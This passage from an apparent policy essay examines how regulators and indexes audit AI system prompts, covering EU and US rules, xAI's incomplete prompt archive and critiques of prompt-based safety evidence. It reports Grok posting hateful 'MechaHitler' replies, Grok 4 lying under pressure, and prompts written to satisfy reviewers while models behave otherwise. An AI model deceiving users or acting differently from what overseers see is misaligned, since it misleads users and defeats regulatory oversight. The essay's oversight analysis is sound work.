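The study also shows why auditors need access to the live product. Lin and colleagues took their prompts from six public collections of leaked or disclosed text, and they acknowledge that they can't be sure the prompts match those in use. They tested authenticity by comparing copies from different collections, but only 50 of the 88 prompts had a counterpart in another collection, and only 22 of those 50 overlapped by more than 70 percent. One copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had 102,000 characters and another had 237,000, because the longer one included the full tool descriptions.

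An audit can also miss a problem by examining the wrong product. The study found no problematic instructions in the main prompt for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That same month, xAI blamed the "MechaHitler" posts on three lines in its X bot's instructions. This part of the study covered only the main chatbots, so it didn't examine those instructions.

A certificate from a review before release may also be out of date after the next edit. An auditor with continuing access to the company's records could instead draw a random sample of real conversations and use software to search everything the model read for instructions missing from the published text. If 3,000 sampled conversations contained none, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had any. An outsider who asks 3,000 questions can conclude this only about instructions that noticeably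 affect the answers.

### What European and American rules require

European regulators may be able to see system prompts that the public can't. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 7.1, signatories must send the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report that describes how they intend each of their most advanced models to behave and includes the model's system prompt. The office handles this information under the Act's confidentiality rules, according to the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The public gets at most a summary of the report, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

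The measure refers to "the system prompt", although one model may have many. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) argues that a company must supply the prompts for all of its own products that use the model. Chan also reasons that these must be the prompts in use, because the Code defines a system prompt as text provided to the model before a user's interaction begins. Chan's interpretation doesn't bind the AI Office, but it is sensible, because if a company could choose which prompt to submit, the office would learn little about its other products.

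Chan suggests that the office could check whether published prompts match the ones in use by asking companies if their prompts are up to date, comparing them with copies that outsiders have extracted, and requesting records of how each company prevents unauthorized changes. These checks would probably reveal an outdated file, but they would be less likely to reveal a line that was in use for four days.

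The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral as signatories of the Code. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Measure 7.1, and Meta declined to sign. xAI is therefore still committed to showing its prompts to regulators, although it has stopped updating the public archive. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from August 2, 2026, for example by demanding information.

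The American rules apply only to what the federal government buys. President Trump's July 23 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. PolicyRisk's *White House Bans 'Woke AI' from Twisting Facts in Government Tools* explains that a company can satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

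The detailed guidance, which White House budget director Russell Vought issued that December, gives system prompts a smaller role than the order might suggest. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to always request an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, resources for users and a way to report bad output. An agency that needs more information may request items from a longer list, which includes system prompts, details of filters and details of any changes a reseller has made. The company gives these documents to the agency, and the guidance doesn't require anyone to publish them.

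The guidance does give a disclosure some force. Vought tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the company refuses to correct a breach. A company could therefore fix an honest mistake, but it would risk losing money if it ignored the problem. In May 2026, DOE's *Acquisition Letter* (2026) brought the guidance to the Energy Department's contracting officers. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

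### Credit for publishing

Public indexes give companies credit for publishing prompts but don't test whether the prompts are in use. The Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index credited xAI with regularly releasing its full prompts, despite the mismatch in July 2025. The Summer 2026 edition, which uses evidence collected up to June 3, repeats this credit, although the same entry dates the archive's last update to December 2025, about half a year earlier. xAI's own page gives an even earlier date. The entry describes the February and May 2025 incidents but doesn't mention the lines missing in July.

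The indicator's definition is better than the entry. The Future of Life Institute defines full transparency as releasing the exact prompts used in deployed systems, keeping version histories and explaining important design decisions. Its assessors also recognized that a published prompt can be incomplete, noting that Anthropic's prompts omit the tool descriptions.

The generous entry can't have helped xAI much. Prompt transparency is one of ten indicators under information sharing, where xAI received a D. OpenAI, which publishes no prompts for its deployed models, received a B-. But the entry misleads anyone who consults it to decide whether xAI's archive is reliable.

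*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Stanford researchers Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), uses a simpler test. It scores companies on 100 indicators worth a point each. A company earns one of those points by publishing the full, verbatim default prompt for at least one distribution channel and explaining how it uses the prompt. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* awards the point because xAI's repository "suffices", though xAI scored only 14 out of 100 overall, tied for last place with the image company Midjourney. The three lines missing from the X bot's prompt needn't have cost xAI the point, because a complete prompt for any other channel would have been enough.

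Either index could improve its scoring with little effort. Assessors could compare the date of the archive's last update with the release date of the newest model, list the products the archive leaves out, and record known mismatches. They could also reserve full credit for companies whose published prompts outsiders can verify.

### Are instructions the right evidence?

Regulators may be wrong to rely on even a perfectly verified prompt. In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) object to treating prompts as primary evidence that a model is safe. They argue that a prompt shows what the developer wants, but that the same instruction can have different effects across tasks, contexts and models. A regulator reads "be truthful" with a shared human understanding of truth, while the model responds according to statistical patterns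 from its training.

Neumann and colleagues foresee two ways a regulator's review of system prompts could go wrong. A company could win approval with well-written instructions that its model doesn't follow, or it could write what the regulator wants to read and use fine-tuning or hidden code to make the model behave differently. They therefore want safety assessments to examine what the system does in its real setting. xAI's own tests support this approach, since Grok 4 often lied under pressure even though its prompt apparently included an instruction to be honest.

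The best reply is that reading a prompt can catch some things that testing misses. Thousands of random test questions can miss an instruction that rarely takes effect, but someone with the complete prompt could find it in minutes. A good instruction proves little, because the model may ignore it, but finding a bad one is informative even before anyone tests whether the model follows it. The users who found Grok's rule about Musk and Trump in February 2025 could ask who had written it without first measuring how often Grok followed it.

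Neumann and colleagues accept much of this. They write that prompt records can show who changed the instructions, when and why, and can expose gaps between a company's public commitments and its practices. But they rightly object to certifying a model as safe because its instructions read well.

They also want companies to keep, with the text of each version, the reasons for the change, the settings in which the company used it, the names of the people who approved it, and tests of how reliably it produces the intended behavior. Those tests give evidence about whether the text made the behavior more likely, which hashes, logs and attestation can't provide. If xAI had kept and published such a record for its X bot, readers in July 2025 could have seen how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each of the three lines.
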